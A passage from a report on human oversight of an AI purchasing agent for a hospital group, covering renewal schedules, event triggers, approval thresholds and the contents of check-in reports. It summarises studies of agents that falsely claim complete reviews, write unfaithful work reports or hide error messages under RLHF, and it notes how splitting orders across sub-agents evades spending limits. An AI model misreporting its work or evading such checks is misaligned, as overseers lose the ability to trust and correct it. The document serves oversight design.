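All of these schedules depend on how often the agent goes off course. The best-known published measure that seems relevant is METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, at which the agent is predicted to succeed half the time. In May 2026, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that the abilities models need for AI research were improving quickly and becoming harder to measure.

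If an agent failed at a constant rate, its chance of getting through t hours of work without a failure would be e^(−λt). At the horizon, H, that chance is one half, so

λ = ln 2 / H

A 16-hour horizon gives a λ of about 0.043 per hour, which would shorten the best interval in the hospital example from 20 hours to about 3. The example's λ of 0.001 per hour corresponds to a horizon of 693 hours.

Horizons are imprecise. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that a systematic error in the human task times as large as the spread between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The interval formula is not very sensitive to errors in λ, so an error of that size in λ would raise the group's total cost by only about 9%. There are much larger problems with what a horizon measures.

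Failures do not seem to arrive at a constant rate. METR gave a GPT-5 agent with a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes a set of tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of them and always failed on another third, so its success depended heavily on the task. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes are barely harder for an AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. If failures arrived at a constant rate, a 30-minute task would offer fifteen times as much opportunity to fail as a 2-minute one.

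Human task time also differs from running time. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent that is five times faster would finish 16 hours' worth of human work in 3.2 hours, so its failure rate per hour of running would be 0.22 rather than 0.043. An agent that watches a household bill for a month, however, runs for 720 hours and may do only a few minutes' worth of human work. METR also regards a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task, and much of purchasing is work of that kind.

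METR's tasks are also self-contained and clearly specified, and most real jobs are neither. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimates for research tasks in October. Without human help, agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. If those tasks averaged three and six hours, the constant-rate formula gives λ values of 0.26 and 0.17, roughly four to six times the figure from a 16-hour horizon. Success also ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models, so a single λ for an agent may mean little until the group specifies the agent's tasks.

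Failing a task is different from straying from a mandate. If the hospital agent cannot get a quote and reports this, it has failed, but the group has lost only a little time. The λ in the interval formula counts problems that go on doing harm until somebody notices. An agent can cause one of these while succeeding at every task, as when sixty sensible supplier changes leave the group dependent on one manufacturer. Some of these problems start outside the agent, and longer horizons would not prevent them. For instance, a bad flu season could make the hospitals want the stock they had asked the agent to run down.

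The group can still use a horizon to identify kinds of jobs that an agent is unlikely to manage unaided. Its own records are a better source for λ, though they accumulate slowly. Suppose the agent works for 1,000 hours and careful reviews find no problems. The true rate could still be as high as 0.003 per hour, since at that rate the group would have a 5% chance of seeing a clean record. With the other figures from the first example, a λ of 0.003 gives an interval of 11.5 hours, so the group would need a much longer clean record before it could safely rely on a 20-hour interval.

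## Events that should bring approval forward

A renewal schedule limits harm that builds up over time, but it cannot stop the agent from signing a bad contract the day after a review. For that, the hospital group needs event triggers, which it can base on the consequences of an action, changes in the agent, changes in the agent's task or surroundings, and the agent's own uncertainty. The thresholds below are invented.

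| What the trigger watches | Threshold for the hospital agent | Decision needed |
|---|---|---|
| Money | An order above $10,000 from the project budget | Approve the order |
| Irreversibility | A contract that the group cannot leave within 90 days | Approve the contract |
| People affected | A product change that more than 200 staff would have to learn | Approve the change |
| The agent | A new underlying model | Renew the mandate |
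| The task or surroundings | A major supplier's bankruptcy, or the purchase of another hospital | Renew the mandate |
| The agent's uncertainty | Two price lists for the same product differ by more than 5% | Answer the agent's question |

Most actions should not set off any trigger. Amazon Web Services' guidance *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts actions into three tiers by impact and reversibility. An agent carries out low-risk, reversible actions alone, notifies someone when it takes medium-risk ones, and waits for approval before taking any that are high-risk or irreversible.

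Irreversible actions seem to be rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million tool uses by agents built on its models, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Even at that rate, a job with 500 tool uses would include four irreversible ones on average. The rate is probably higher in purchasing than in software engineering, which made up almost half of the sample.

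### Six classes of change

A spending threshold cannot detect whether the agent or its situation has changed since the group approved it. Zhang and Zhang divide these changes into six classes, and their transition envelope lists the changes after which a grant remains valid. This report adds the hospital examples.

| Class | Hospital example | Typical response |
|---|---|---|
| Control state | The agent gets a new model or rewrites its purchasing procedure | Assess the agent again, and continue only if the grant allows this kind of change |
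| Capability | A price-comparison tool gains a checkout function | Work out afresh what the agent can do, then cut its powers or request a new grant |
| Delegation | A new sub-agent takes over the glove negotiations | Give the sub-agent only the powers that job needs |
| Task or phase | The agent moves from drafting contracts to sending them | Require approval before the move |
| Trust context | The agent saves a line from a supplier's email as a standing rule | Record where the rule came from, and review it before any high-impact action |
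| Enforcement | Someone switches off the purchasing log | Block protected actions until a person with higher authority has dealt with the change |

The classes overlap. The supplier's line, once saved, changes the agent's control state as well as its trust context.

A change of phase is the easiest of these events to miss, because a monitor that compares today's agent with the one the group approved in January would find no difference. In Zhang and Zhang's example, a coding agent has been editing and testing software on one machine and now starts to push its work to a shared server. Its model, instructions and list of tools are exactly the same, but its next action will affect other people's systems. The hospital agent goes through the same kind of change when it stops drafting a contract for infusion pumps and sends the draft to the manufacturer.

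The grant therefore has to specify the phase, and the agent should not declare which phase it is in. One way to enforce this is to withhold the credential for sending contracts until a person has approved the change of phase.

### Many small steps

Suppose the agent orders twenty product trials at $9,000 each. Every order is under the $10,000 limit, so the agent spends $180,000, or 60% of the first quarter's $300,000, without any approval. This can happen even if the agent isn't trying to evade the limit, because $9,000 may be what a trial costs.

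A running total solves this. Suppose the agent also needs approval for any order that would take its spending since the last approval above $50,000. The first five $9,000 orders come to $45,000 and go through. The sixth would bring the total to $54,000, so the agent has to ask. If the purchasing director approves it and the total resets to zero, the agent asks again at the twelfth and eighteenth orders. She makes three decisions instead of none or twenty, and can review six orders together each time.

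If the total reset every month, the agent could order five trials a month for four months and never need approval. It could also avoid approval by giving five trials to each of four sub-agents if each had a separate count, because each count would stop at $45,000. Zhang and Zhang's model has this weakness, because it caps each sub-agent's budget at its parent's but does not add up the budgets of siblings. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* requires sub-agents' combined budgets to fit within the parent's. The group can apply the same principle to approval thresholds by counting every sub-agent's orders in one ledger.

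Some cumulative changes do not show up in spending. Each of the sixty supplier changes that left the group dependent on one manufacturer saved money. To catch this dependence, the group would need to track each manufacturer's share of its surgical supplies and require approval before any share exceeds a limit, such as 40%.

An agent's abilities can also accumulate. Zhang and Zhang describe an agent that installs a permitted software package and then makes a permitted change to its settings. Together, these actions open a network connection that neither would open alone. Zhang and Zhang call this *compositional drift* and regard it as the main problem their model leaves open. Before each action, a cautious monitor can estimate everything the agent could now achieve by combining its permitted actions. Computing this exactly is impossible in general, so the monitor has to overestimate and will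 sometimes block harmless work.

### False alarms and misses

A lower threshold catches more mistakes but interrupts more good work. For single orders, the group can calculate the point at which an approval prevents as much loss as it costs. Let c be the cost of one approval, m the chance that an order is a mistake, s the share of the order's value that a mistake wastes, and p the detection probability. The break-even order value is

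V* = c/(msp)

If an approval costs $50, one order in a hundred is a mistake, each mistake wastes half the order's value, and the director catches every mistake, then V* is $10,000. If she catches only half of them, V* rises to $20,000 because each request prevents less loss. Helping her catch more mistakes would be a better response than asking her less often. The formula treats each order separately, so the group still needs the running total.

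Zhang and Zhang compare several rules for handling changes in the agent. A grant tied to an exact fingerprint of the agent's whole state lapses after any change, even a harmless one such as saving a note. A grant tied to the list of tools causes far fewer interruptions, but it misses changes in phase, control state, delegation and enforcement.

The right balance between misses and false alarms depends on which does more harm. In *MI9*, a framework for supervising agents at run time, Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025) prefer misses, arguing that halting legitimate work by mistake often does more harm. Their rule engine follows sequences of events, such as a bank transfer that a manager must approve within 60 seconds. When event records arrive too far out of order, the engine may overlook a violation, but they maintain that it will never report a false one. That guarantee seems too strong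 even for their own example, since an approval whose record arrived late would look like a missing approval. Their preference is reasonable for an order that the hospital group can cancel, but for a five-year contract, a day's unnecessary delay is almost certainly less harmful than a miss.

### A result from control theory

Engineers have a similar choice when they design a controller, which can act at fixed times or only when a measurement passes a limit. Åström and Bernhardsson (1999), in *Comparison of Periodic and Event Based Sampling for First-Order Stochastic Systems*, compared the two for a quantity x that wanders at random and that the controller is meant to keep near zero. They measured performance by the average of x², which is the variance of x.

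Suppose first that the controller resets x to zero at a fixed interval h. In suitable units, the variance of x at time t after a reset is t, so it rises from 0 to h between resets and averages h/2.

An event-based controller instead resets x only when it reaches d or −d, which takes d² units of time on average. Because x spends more time near zero than near the limits, its variance is only d²/6. Setting d² = h makes both controllers act equally often on average. The event-based variance is then h/6, a third of the periodic one, so the periodic controller would have to act three times as often to do as well. Åström and Bernhardsson's main figure for this ratio is higher, at 3 + √3 or about 4.7, because their conventional periodic controller applies a steady correction over each interval instead of an instant reset.

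The advantage comes from the timing of resets. A periodic controller sometimes resets x when it is already close to zero, and at other times lets it drift far from zero before the next reset is due. The gap between the methods is larger when deviations compound and the controller acts rarely. This resembles an agent whose March and April plans rely on a false saving from February.

*Optimal sampling and performance comparison of periodic and event based impulse control* (2012) later found that event-based control also has an advantage in a class of more complicated systems. *Sporadic control of first-order linear stochastic systems* found that event-based control can still outperform periodic control when the designer imposes a minimum time between actions, as any real system requires. The hospital group would also want a minimum time between approval requests, so that thirty related triggers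 in one morning reach the director as one request.

The threefold advantage rests on strong assumptions:

- One number captures how far off course the system is.
- The controller measures that number exactly and continuously. (Measuring at short fixed intervals works nearly as well.)
- The disturbances are random and do not favour one direction.
- Each correction works instantly and completely.

No mandate meets all of these, so the result supports using triggers, but the group cannot use it to determine how many reviews triggers would save.

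The assumption about measurement is the most important in practice. If a faulty sensor always reads zero, an event-based controller never acts and x can drift without limit. A periodic controller that relied on the same sensor would do no better. But a scheduled review by a person happens whatever the sensor reads, and the person can check other evidence, such as by phoning a ward to ask whether the gloves arrived. With triggers alone, a month without an alert could mean that all is well or that the measurements are wrong. The group should therefore take its measurements from systems that the agent cannot write to, and keep scheduled reviews in case the triggers fail. A trigger based on departures from a forecast, like the cost-overrun rules for US weapons programmes, needs equally independent figures.

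### When the agent asks

Sometimes the agent can notice a problem, such as two conflicting instructions, before anyone else can. The best available data on how often an agent stops on its own comes from Anthropic's study of 500,000 sessions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The study counted turns. A turn starts when the agent begins work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted in 7.1%, according to an account of the study by the software company Cosmic. Claude asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

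Few of those stops resembled a request for renewal, and an agent can be good at asking how to do a job without asking whether the job should continue. Claude stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to gather test results or diagnostic information in 21%, and to clarify a vague request in 13%. Only 11% of the stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting.

The counts also leave out the occasions when Claude should have asked and did not, and Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments. Users' interruptions give some indication of these missed occasions. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, which suggests that the agent often failed to detect gaps in its information. Experienced users had moved from approving steps to watching the work. They let Claude run without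 approving each action in a larger share of sessions than new users did, but they interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%.

That safeguard largely disappears in a long unattended job. The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, usually with a user nearby, whereas nobody watches the hospital agent overnight. Santos-Grueiro's tests give another reason for caution, because leading models often missed changes they could have detected with their own tools. The group should encourage the agent to ask, but it should keep every other trigger just as strict even if the agent asks often.

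### Who decides that a change is significant

The person who judges whether a vaguely worded trigger applies is often the one who would have to do the extra work. The federal rule that required agencies to reauthorize a computer system after a "significant change" had this problem. A 2009 NIST draft defined the term as any change with "the potential to affect the security state of an information system". In a consultation comment preserved in OWASP's *Talk:Industry:Project Review/NIST SP 800-37r1 FPD Appendix F* (2009), Dan Philpott objected that this covered almost any activity on a computer and proposed limiting it to changes "likely to affect" security.

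Walter Houser said that while "significant change" had no definition, many people concluded that no change ever needed to count as significant, largely to avoid reauthorization. He also warned that agencies might put off valuable upgrades for the same reason. This is one practitioner's account, without figures to support it, but the manager who runs the hospital agent would have a clear incentive to call a new model a minor update if it otherwise meant weeks of review.

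Houser wanted reauthorization only after a fundamental transformation of a system's architecture, mission or technology. That would remove most of the temptation to avoid review, because few changes would trigger one. The hospital group would do better to replace "significant" with conditions that software can check, such as a different model version, and to let someone other than the agent's manager decide doubtful cases. It can also make the review smaller, so people have less reason to avoid it.

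The EU's AI Act uses a similar term, "substantial modification", for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under the Act, a conformity assessment checks that such a system meets the requirements. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the think tank CERRE, explains that a change is substantial if it was not foreseen or planned for in the original assessment and either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. The modified system then counts as new and needs another assessment. General EU product guidance allows a manufacturer to skip tests on anything the change did not affect, so admitting a change creates less work.

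Because the definition compares each change with a written baseline, a change is harder to dismiss afterwards. But Schnurr points out that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the first assessment, so some of the temptation to avoid re-assessment moves to that stage. The hospital group could likewise define its transition envelope too broadly, for example by accepting "any update from the current vendor".

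The high-risk rules do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, the first set of amendments to the Act, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The amended Act still requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification, which its AI Office was preparing in June. An agent that buys gloves would probably not be high-risk anyway, since the category covers uses such as hiring, education and law enforcement.

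Even a clear definition may not cover a change that starts in another system. Schnurr imagines a hospital with four AI systems from different vendors. One scores each patient's surgical risk, and another uses that score to set the sensitivity of its alarms after the operation. The first vendor recalibrates its system on newer patient data, under a plan it declared in advance, and the scores become more accurate for elderly patients. The alarms may now work less well, although nobody has changed the alarm system and neither system has undergone a substantial modification. The purchasing agent would face the same risk if it ordered stock based on another system's forecast of occupied beds. The group therefore needs a trigger for updates to any system whose output the agent relies on, and it will have to ask the vendors of those systems to announce even routine updates.

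## What a report must contain for renewal to be informed

Shortly before 31 March, the purchasing director reads the agent's check-in report and decides whether the agent may continue. The report is worth preparing only if its contents could lead her to refuse, or at least to change the mandate.

### What a report is worth

Suppose that renewing for another quarter gains the group $100,000 if the agent is on course and loses it $500,000 if not. There is a 10% chance that the agent is off course, and refusing is worth nothing either way. If the director renews blindly, the expected value is

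0.9 × $100,000 − 0.1 × $500,000 = $40,000

With a perfect report, she would renew only when the agent is on course, for an expected value of 0.9 × $100,000, or $90,000. Therefore, no report can be worth more than $50,000 to her.

Now suppose the report reveals trouble only one time in five when there is trouble, and never raises a false alarm. She refuses in 2% of cases and unknowingly renews an off-course agent in 8%:

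0.9 × $100,000 − 0.08 × $500,000 = $50,000

This report adds $10,000 in value, enough to justify a $5,000 review. But a clean report is weak reassurance, because it lowers the estimated chance of trouble only from 10% to about 8.2%.

The director should refuse once the chance of trouble passes one in six, where the expected gain and loss are equal. News that raised it from 10% to 15% would be worrying but should not change her decision. False alarms also cost money, because she then stops an agent that was doing well. If the report reveals real trouble with probability s and raises a false alarm with probability f, acting on its warnings adds

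$50,000s − $90,000f

With s at 0.2, the gain disappears when f reaches 11%, and beyond that she should ignore the warnings.

A riskier agent needs a better report. If the chance of trouble were 20%, renewing without a report would lose $20,000 on average, so she should refuse unless a report gave her reason to renew. If a report that catches one problem in five came back clean, the chance of trouble would fall to exactly one in six, where renewal only breaks even, so that report would be worth nothing. A perfect report would be worth $80,000.

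### From decisions to contents

The director must decide whether the agent is on course, which powers it keeps, how much it may spend and whether the group still wants the 10%. Each item is in the table because it could change one of those decisions.

| Item | What the director needs it for | A finding that could change her decision |
|---|---|---|
| Results against the goal | To judge whether the work is worth continuing | Most of the savings are delayed orders |
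| Work not done | To see what the results leave out | The agent skipped every trial that needed surgeons' consent |
| Side effects | To weigh harm against savings | Wards ran out of gloves |
| Money and access now held | To remove powers the agent no longer needs | The agent can still read staff records from a finished task |
| Commitments made | To know what the group owes, whoever runs the project | One contract runs for three years |
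| Changes in the agent | To judge whether the January assessment still applies | The agent saved a supplier's suggestion as a standing rule |
| Doubts about the goal | To decide whether the group still wants it | The cheapest savings come from emptying storerooms |
| The next period's plan | To know what she would be authorizing, and to judge the next report | The plan relies on a contract above the agent's limit |
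| The cost of stopping | To see whether refusal is still practical | No employee knows the new suppliers |

Results are the easiest item to overstate without inventing anything. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that was fixing a plugin that hung on starting. The agent ran one start-up test, which used a stand-in for the real client and finished in 19 milliseconds. It then assured the user that the plugin would start normally, but the user's next attempt hung. The test had not established that the plugin would start with the real client. The paper recommends that agents state what each action establishes and list unfinished checks separately, though nobody has yet tested whether this improves readers' decisions. For the hospital agent, a signed price list establishes that the price is lower, but confirming a saving requires later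 invoices.

The report should also list choices the agent made without asking. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, give the example of an agent that drops incomplete records from an analysis. This may be reasonable, but it changes which people the results describe. They also made 500 small software changes that each altered documented behaviour but still passed every existing test. One replaced exact matching with approximate matching in a scoring program, so the same score no longer meant the same thing. The hospital agent could similarly compare prices per box when suppliers have changed their box sizes.

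Side effects include information the agent has shared. Wei and Xiong point out that revoking an agent's access does not take back what it has already released. If a supplier has seen the group's order volumes, the director needs to know before the next negotiation, even if she ends the mandate.

### When silence is not bad news

The group could instead let the agent choose what to report and treat any omission as bad news. Economists have an argument that this should work. Suppose the agent's savings are equally likely to be $0, $20,000, $40,000, $60,000 or $80,000, and it may withhold the figure but not falsify it. If the director assumed that a missing figure was the average, $40,000, an agent that had saved $60,000 or $80,000 would do better to report it. She would realise this and take a missing figure to be one of the lower three, which average $20,000, so an agent with $40,000 would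 report too. By the same reasoning, so would an agent with $20,000. Only an agent that had saved nothing would stay silent, so the director could infer that a missing figure meant $0.

In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proved a general version for a salesman and a sceptical buyer. The salesman can always disclose everything, so the buyer's estimate of his product is never lower than it would be under full disclosure. A rational buyer's estimates are correct on average, so if none are too low, none can be too high, and each must equal the estimate that full disclosure would produce. Milgrom credits Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument in a 1980 working paper.

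The proof requires that the salesman cannot lie and that the buyer can tell when he is withholding something. The hospital group can rely on neither condition, because agents sometimes report things that did not happen, and the director may not know whether the agent has a figure to withhold. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the agent never measured its savings. If the report omits the figure, her best estimate is then about $31,000, so an agent that measured $0 or $20,000 gains by leaving it out.

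She must also be able to take in everything she receives. Milgrom considered a buyer who can absorb only a fixed number of facts and found an equilibrium in which the salesman always reports the most favourable ones, so the buyer learns only the best news even though she is sceptical. This is probably the most important condition for a director with only an hour to spare.

Silence can also have innocent causes. *False Modesty* (Harbaugh and To, 2005) shows that people may withhold good news because announcing it makes them look too eager, and tests this idea by looking at when academics call themselves "Dr" in voicemail greetings. An agent may also forget to report. In tests in *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), agents met a reporting requirement 99% of the time when it applied to their final reply, but only 44% to 57% of the time when it applied throughout a task, depending on the form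 of the report.

The group should therefore choose the report's items itself and require an entry for each, allowing "not measured" as an answer. Software can reject a report with a blank entry before it reaches the director. These rules won't prevent false entries, but they stop the agent from choosing which facts the director spends her hour on.

### What a partial view rewards

A related theory predicts how an AI model will behave if people train it on work they can only partly see. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people compare pairs of attempts and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Let G be the true value of an attempt, and G_obs the value that the evaluator expects from what she can see. They define two errors:

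E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G)  and  E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs)

E⁺ measures how much the evaluator overestimates the attempt, and E⁻ measures how much she underestimates it. Training favours behaviour with a high average G_obs, the value she perceives, regardless of its true value, G. Lang and colleagues define two distortions by comparing the behaviour that looks best to her with the behaviour that is best.

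- *Deceptive inflation* makes the work look better while increasing the average overestimate.
- *Overjustification* reduces the average underestimate but makes the work itself worse. Their example is a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much he has done, which leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

They prove that whenever the two behaviours differ, the best-looking one shows at least one of these distortions. The theorem assumes that what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees. Apparent value minus true value equals E⁺ minus E⁻. The best-looking behaviour has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the other, so its E⁺ must be higher, its E⁻ lower, or both.

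How the evaluator interprets silence can affect which distortion appears. In one of the paper's examples, an agent installs software and can hide its error messages. If the evaluator rarely suspects hidden errors, the agent learns to hide them. In another, a successful installation normally produces no message, and a suspicious evaluator assumes that the agent skipped it. The agent then learns to print a long, unwanted log. Milgrom's argument relies on scepticism, but these examples show that scepticism can also lead to reports with too much detail. A director who trusts the agent may never hear about a failed suture trial, but if she is suspicious, she may get ten pages about gloves that she doesn't need.

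The theory concerns training, so it applies to renewals only if someone uses the director's decisions to train the agent, or if earlier training has already taught it these habits. It is also too optimistic in one respect, because Lang and colleagues assume that the evaluator's view depends only on what happened. They leave out agents that describe their own results, as an agent does when it writes a self-report or assures an owner that the investments it manages are growing.

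They suggest two remedies. The first is to take account of the evaluator's limited view during training, which produced the best behaviour in three of four small simulated cases. The second is to let the evaluator question the agent, and later measurements support this. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, wrote nearly 4,800 questions about the state of 37 coding tasks. An AI model that read only the agents' reports and the users' instructions scored 52.0%, and the same model scored 92.7% with the full record. The agents scored 93.6% when asked directly. At the end of 30 tasks that the agents had completed successfully, the model still scored 35 points lower with the reports than with the full record.

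So the agents could have supplied most of the missing information if someone had asked for it. In one task, the agent noticed that changing a password could cause a server error on the user's other devices but never reported it, and a supervisor would probably not have thought to ask. The hospital group can reduce the problem with standing questions, such as "What could go wrong that you have not mentioned?", and the director can add her own.

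### What trial monitoring boards receive

Since the early 1960s, some clinical trials have had a data monitoring committee, a group of independent experts who review reports of the accumulating results and recommend that the trial continue, change or stop. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes good practice for these committees in *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), which it still listed as a draft in July 2026.

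A charter, ideally in place before the trial starts, sets out the committee's questions, the data it will receive and the recommendations it may make. The committee's reports usually have two parts. The open part covers the conduct of the trial, such as recruitment, dropouts and late data, and the company running the trial may read it. The closed part compares patients who received the treatment with those who did not. Normally only the committee and the statistician who prepared the closed part see it, because knowing the early results could influence how people run the trial. *Data and Safety Monitoring Board Best Practices in Clinical Trials* recommends that statisticians from outside the company prepare both parts. The hospital group has less need for secrecy, but it can divide the authorship in a similar way, with the agent describing its work and the finance department supplying the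 results.

The FDA wants data monitoring committees to see benefits and harms together. *Data Monitoring Committees Need Complete Data to Protect Patients*, from the Duke Clinical Research Institute, says that committees often receive only the data that someone thought necessary for judging safety, and so lack context. The hospital's director also needs to see benefits and harms together, because a one-day glove shortage might be tolerable for a saving of $1 million but not for one of $40,000. The FDA also says that stopping a trial for harm usually takes less proof than stopping it for benefit, which seems a sensible rule for an agent too.

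It is just as important for the report to compare the agent's savings with price changes for similar products that the agent does not handle. Some patients in a trial will have heart attacks whatever they take, so the committee must compare the rates in the two groups. Likewise, glove prices may fall for every hospital in the country, and without a comparison the director could renew the agent for savings it did not cause.

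Trial reports offer no model for several items in the hospital's list, because a drug does not sign contracts, acquire passwords or rewrite its own procedures. The list also cannot cover everything in advance. Kim (2011) argues in *Interim reports for data monitoring committee review vs final reports* that interim reports must stay flexible enough to address concerns that arise during a trial. The group can combine a fixed core of items, which the agent may not shorten, with a few questions that the director sets for each renewal.

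### Length and comprehension

A complete report can still be unreadable. *DMC reports in the 21st century* (Vandemeulebroecke, Baillie and colleagues, 2023) notes that a trial with a few hundred patients can easily produce a report of more than 1,000 pages, which committee members have only a few hours to read. Some reports have no table of contents, and readers struggle to find what has changed since the last meeting. *Data Monitoring Committee Reports* (Zeng, Hamasaki and Evans, 2025) similarly criticizes reports that overwhelm readers with detail but still omit necessary information.

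Vandemeulebroecke and colleagues blame this partly on companies that want to protect themselves by supplying everything. They would start with the committee's questions, such as whether one group is suffering more harm and whether the groups already differed at the outset. Their proposed report begins with a short summary of the trial, recent changes and the committee's previous recommendations, then gives an overview and leaves detailed tables to an appendix. This advice is based on experience, not an experiment. Following it, reports for the hospital agent's later renewals would open with the director's last decision and what the agent did about it.

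Xu and colleagues provide some evidence on length. The agents' accumulated reports averaged about 6,600 characters. A structured summary less than half as long scored 45.2%, only 7 points below the reports. The full terminal display, almost four times as long as the reports, scored 73.6%. Rewriting the reports at the same length, using the full record, added about 8 points. These scores come from an AI model that reads every word, so a busy person would probably gain less from the longer text.

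Reports also need specific evidence. Two human annotators judged that more than half of the missing information was about things the reports had mentioned in too little detail. Just mentioning a missing fact did not help, but adding the evidence raised scores by 19 points over the mention alone. Writing "we had some supply issues" is therefore little better than leaving the problem out, while "two wards had no medium gloves on 9 February" gives the detail in only a few more words.

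People will look for shortcuts in any report. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers, 12 of them from Microsoft, where the researchers work. The developers settled for efficient rather than perfect oversight, for example by treating passing tests as a guarantee that code was correct. A director could treat a single savings figure the same way, so the figure at the top of the report needs particular care.

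### Two reports on the same work

Suppose the hospitals spend $24 million a year on supplies, including a total of $4 million in January and February. In mid-March the agent could describe the same work in either of these ways.

| | Poor report | Good report |
|---|---|---|
| Results | "We have identified $150,000 in savings and are on track for 10%." | Invoices are $90,000 below last year's. Of that, $35,000 is orders moved to April and $15,000 is spare stock used up. Lasting price cuts come to $40,000, or 1% of spending. Source: finance ledger. |
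| Work not done | "Product trials are progressing well." | Three of eight trials have not started. Surgeons rejected the cheaper suture. |
| Side effects | "No significant issues." | Two wards had no medium gloves on 9 February. One manufacturer's share of surgical supplies rose from 22% to 34%. Four suppliers now know our order volumes. |
| Money and access | "Within budget." | Spent: $210,000 of $300,000. The agent can read purchasing records, email suppliers and sign contracts up to $20,000. It no longer needs access to staff rotas. |
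| Commitments | "We have built strong supplier relationships." | Fourteen contracts, worth $230,000 in total. The longest runs to 30 September. |
| Changes and choices | No entry | Same model as in January. Since 12 February the agent has ignored suppliers that take more than five days to reply. Nobody asked for this rule. |
| Doubts about the goal | No entry | Spare stock has fallen from 30 days' supply to 22. Does the group want savings of this kind? |
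| Next quarter | "Continue to optimise spending." | Finish the trials and renegotiate glove prices, for $300,000. Forecast: lasting price cuts of 3% by 30 June. |
| Cost of stopping | "Stopping now would put savings at risk." | About $18,000, for a buyer to take over the contracts within six weeks. |
| Main reason to refuse | No entry | Lasting savings are 1% after two months, against a goal of 10%. |

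The poor report reaches $150,000 by adding the whole $90,000 fall in invoices to the $60,000 that the agent expects to save on contracts starting in April, so the figure need not be a lie. But if the group raises the agent's contract limit to $100,000 once recorded savings reach $50,000, the agent would qualify for the increase under the poor report but not under the good one, which records $40,000.

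With the good report, the director can renew the agent until 30 June, keep the $20,000 limit, remove its access to the rotas and tell it to restore the spare stock. If the group had decided in January to stop unless lasting savings reached 2% by March, she would refuse renewal based on the same report.

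## Agents' own accounts against independent records

An agent's account of its own work is a *self-report*. The purchasing director cannot tell from reading a check-in report whether the agent's figure of $40,000 in lasting savings is correct, but she can check it against an *independent record*, a log or measurement from a system the agent cannot write to or alter. Three studies from late 2026 compared self-reports with such records and found enough errors that the hospital group should not renew a mandate on a self-report alone.

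### Claims to have read everything

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents to review sets of files and then checked which files the agents had opened. Their test, OverclaimBench, has five tasks: auditing the security of a billing service (100 files), reviewing a cloud computing set-up (100), deciding whether a payments service is ready for release (221), vetting mathematical proofs (240) and planning a software team's work from its backlog (519). Each agent wrote a one-page brief and described the scope of its review. Each of the eight commercial models could fit all the files for any one task in its context window.

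Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three coding tasks, which left 1,140 runs. A file counted as read if any search or command returned at least one line unique to it. Even under this lenient definition, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs.

Smyth and colleagues call an incomplete run misleading if the agent claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap, and 80.4% of the incomplete runs met that definition. They also planted defects in the files to see how leaving material unread affected the reviews.

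| What the agent did | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Left files unread and admitted it | 152 | 76.8% |
| Left files unread and did not mention it | 213 | 42.0% |
| Left files unread and claimed a complete review | 409 | 58.2% |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that opened everything. The false claim does not itself cause the misses, since agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had read all the relevant lines and 1.8% when they had not. But a reader who believes the claim has no reason to check again. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed defects at an even higher rate, partly because many of their runs were proof reviews, where defects were hard to spot, but their readers knew that the review was incomplete.

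Some of the false claims were extreme. Claude Sonnet 5 reported that it had read all 240 proofs in full, but it had opened only one. Other reports were misleading without containing a false statement. GPT-5.6-terra correctly wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but it had never opened 85 of them.

More capable models were no more candid about incomplete reviews. Smyth and colleagues ran another 1,200 reviews, requiring sub-agents in half and prohibiting them in the other half. Requiring sub-agents cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600, but the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 81% to 94%. Misleading reports still fell overall, from 46% of all runs to 30.5%.

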